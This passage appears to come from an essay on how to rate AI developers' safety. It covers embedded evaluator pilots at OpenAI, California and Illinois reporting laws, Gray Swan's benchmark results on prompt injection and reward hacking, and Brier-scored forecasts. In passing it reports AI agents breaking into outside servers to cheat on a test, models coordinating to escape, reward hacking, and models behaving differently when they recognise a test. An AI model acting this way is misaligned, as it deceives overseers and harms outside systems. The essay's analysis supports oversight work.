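| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
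| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators have substantial access. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI, can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR can examine models' attempts at tasks in OpenAI's largest reinforcement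 learning run, along with the run's monitoring records. For that one run, this could provide both a count of incidents and the number of attempts, which no rater has had before.

But this falls short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale Collective, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied in the same story that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

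The ban on publishing about internal models matters most for a ranking. Under the same terms, Transluce could not have told the public what it found about the unreleased research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Apollo's pilot covers internal use, which reduces the gap, but its reports can also be redacted.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible, the work is valuable, and nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. He also notes that none of the pilots will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Most of the cases that could have tested a grade, including the computing power and GPT-5.3-Codex, raise that question.

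Raters could measure the terms of evaluators' access. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did so, a rater could compare companies by the share of requests they granted. A company could keep that share high by negotiating a narrow scope at the outset, so the rater would also need to count the requests evaluators made during those negotiations.

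### Reports and audits required by law

Besides the duty to follow a published framework, California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

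The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it subverts the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and substantially increases the risk of catastrophe. If an agent breaks into another company's servers to cheat on a test, the incident can easily fall outside these categories.

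Raters will learn little from the incident reports that developers do file. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents. A rater could learn that developers reported six incidents but not whether they came from six companies or one. For the reports to be useful in rankings, the state would have to name the companies, at least after a delay, and also collect the number of agent runs.

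Illinois will go further with SB 315, which requires an annual outside audit of large developers from January 2028. How much it adds will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with vague rules will pass more easily than one with strict rules, and a ranking based on the audits could put them in the wrong order. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by having auditors also compare practices with outside standards.

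### Measuring what models do

Raters can test a publicly available model without inside access. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker does this with 17 benchmarks for models acting as agents. According to iAfrica, these include tests for reward hacking, prompt injection, manipulative design ("dark patterns"), excessive use of tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) and ideological bias.

Models can differ widely in how well they resist attack. Within 15 prompt injection attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Models with openly released weights generally did worse than closed ones. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

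That last result is a reason to read low percentages with care. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Argon's figure would imply a success rate of about 0.16 percent per attack. An agent that met 100 attacks would have about a 14 percent chance of falling for at least one. A customer whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day needs to know the rate per attack as well as the score.

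Gray Swan says that its public evaluations are independently funded and that it has the final say over the findings. But Nvidia, whose models the tracker tests, helped Gray Swan develop 12 further benchmarks, which is a possible conflict of interest. Nvidia still ranked last on prompt injection.

A benchmark result is closer to an outcome than a policy document is, because it measures what a model did. A company can promise to reduce reward hacking without doing so, while a rate of 0.8 percent on a benchmark measures how often the model did it during the test. But models sometimes recognise a test, and Apollo Research's work with OpenAI has shown that this awareness affects how they behave, so the result may not match their behaviour in ordinary use.

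Even a perfect benchmark would reveal little about the company's decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring agreements, lists the choices OpenAI's staff faced leading up to the Hugging Face attack: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume after a partial repair. A well-behaved model reduces the damage a bad decision can do, but a benchmark can't show what the same managers would decide about the next model.

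### Grades as forecasts

Instead of giving a company a C+, a rater could publish the probability that a defined event will happen there by a set date. This would avoid much of the argument about what grades mean. The rater would also name in advance who will judge whether the event happened and what evidence they will accept. An incident might count only if a victim, a regulator or an outside researcher documented it, so that a company would gain less by not disclosing it.

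The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are. For each forecast, take the probability *p* and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the result, then average over all *N* forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The table shows an invented example with two companies and four events, all to be judged at the end of 2027.

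| Event by 31 December 2027 | Industry average | Company A: forecast | Company A: happened? | Company A: squared error | Company B: forecast | Company B: happened? | Company B: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a major model without a timely system card | 30% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Weakens its safety framework | 50% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
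| An agent enters an outside system without permission | 30% | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Breaks a written deployment rule | 20% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.068** | | | **0.095** |

These scores measure the accuracy of the rater's forecasts, so the slightly better score for Company A does not mean that A is safer than Company B. Comparing the rater with a forecaster who gave every company the industry average shows whether the rater knew anything useful. That forecaster would have scored 0.218 on each company, so the rater did much better on both.

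The probabilities also show differences between companies that a single grade hides. Company A publishes its documents on time but lets its agents escape, while Company B does roughly the opposite. A hospital choosing software and an official worried about hacking might reasonably rank them differently.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a rater correctly believes that an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, forecasting 30 percent gives an expected score of 0.21. That is better than the 0.25 expected from forecasting 50 percent or the 0.30 from forecasting zero. A rater who wants a good record therefore has no reason to exaggerate a danger for publicity or play it down to please a company.

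Eight forecasts are far too few to judge a rater. If Company A's agents had stayed out of other systems, the rater's score for A would have been 0.168, worse than the 0.118 for the industry average. Rating nine companies on four events would give 36 forecasts a year, but they would not be independent. All four companies with pause commitments weakened them, so a rater who correctly forecast the pressure of competition would have had four correct forecasts from one good judgement. Still, this approach has an advantage over ranking companies by grade, because each added type of event provides more evidence even if the number of companies stays the same.

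### Gaming, capture and secret evidence

Companies will optimise for any measure that affects their reputation. They could train a model on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or run fewer dangerous tests so that they have fewer incidents to report. Raters can make this harder by keeping some test questions secret, changing the questions regularly and reporting incidents per run. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. No design would prevent gaming entirely, but measures differ in what companies must do to improve their scores. A company can raise a score for documents by writing better ones, but to reduce the break-ins that victims report, it would probably have to contain its agents better or run fewer of them, and either would make the victims safer.

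Evaluators who depend on a company for access, money or future work may go easy on it. The Reuters reports cite experts who worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and using standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that regulates financial auditors in the US.

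Companies could help by disclosing who tests their models. In answers to the Index's survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company wrote that it used outside organisations for evaluation but preferred "not to disclose their identities". Nobody can judge whether an unnamed tester is independent, so a rater should give such testing little or no credit. METR questioned Anthropic's threshold after Anthropic had given it access, which suggests that access doesn't always lead to a favourable verdict.

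Secret evidence is the hardest problem, because readers can't check it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk.

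Both concerns are reasonable, and METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from the table where they have to trust METR, but not whether METR is trustworthy. Even the evaluators may not be able to check everything. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

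Scored forecasts partly solve this problem. An evaluator that has seen secret logs can publish a probability that the company will have a certain kind of incident within a year, without revealing the logs' contents. Once enough forecasts have come due, readers can check the evaluator's record, even though they can't check its reasoning. The evaluator would have to exclude incidents it already knew about, since reporting those isn't forecasting. The method works poorly for catastrophes that nobody expects within the year, so readers would still depend on the evaluator's evidence and independence when judging those risks.
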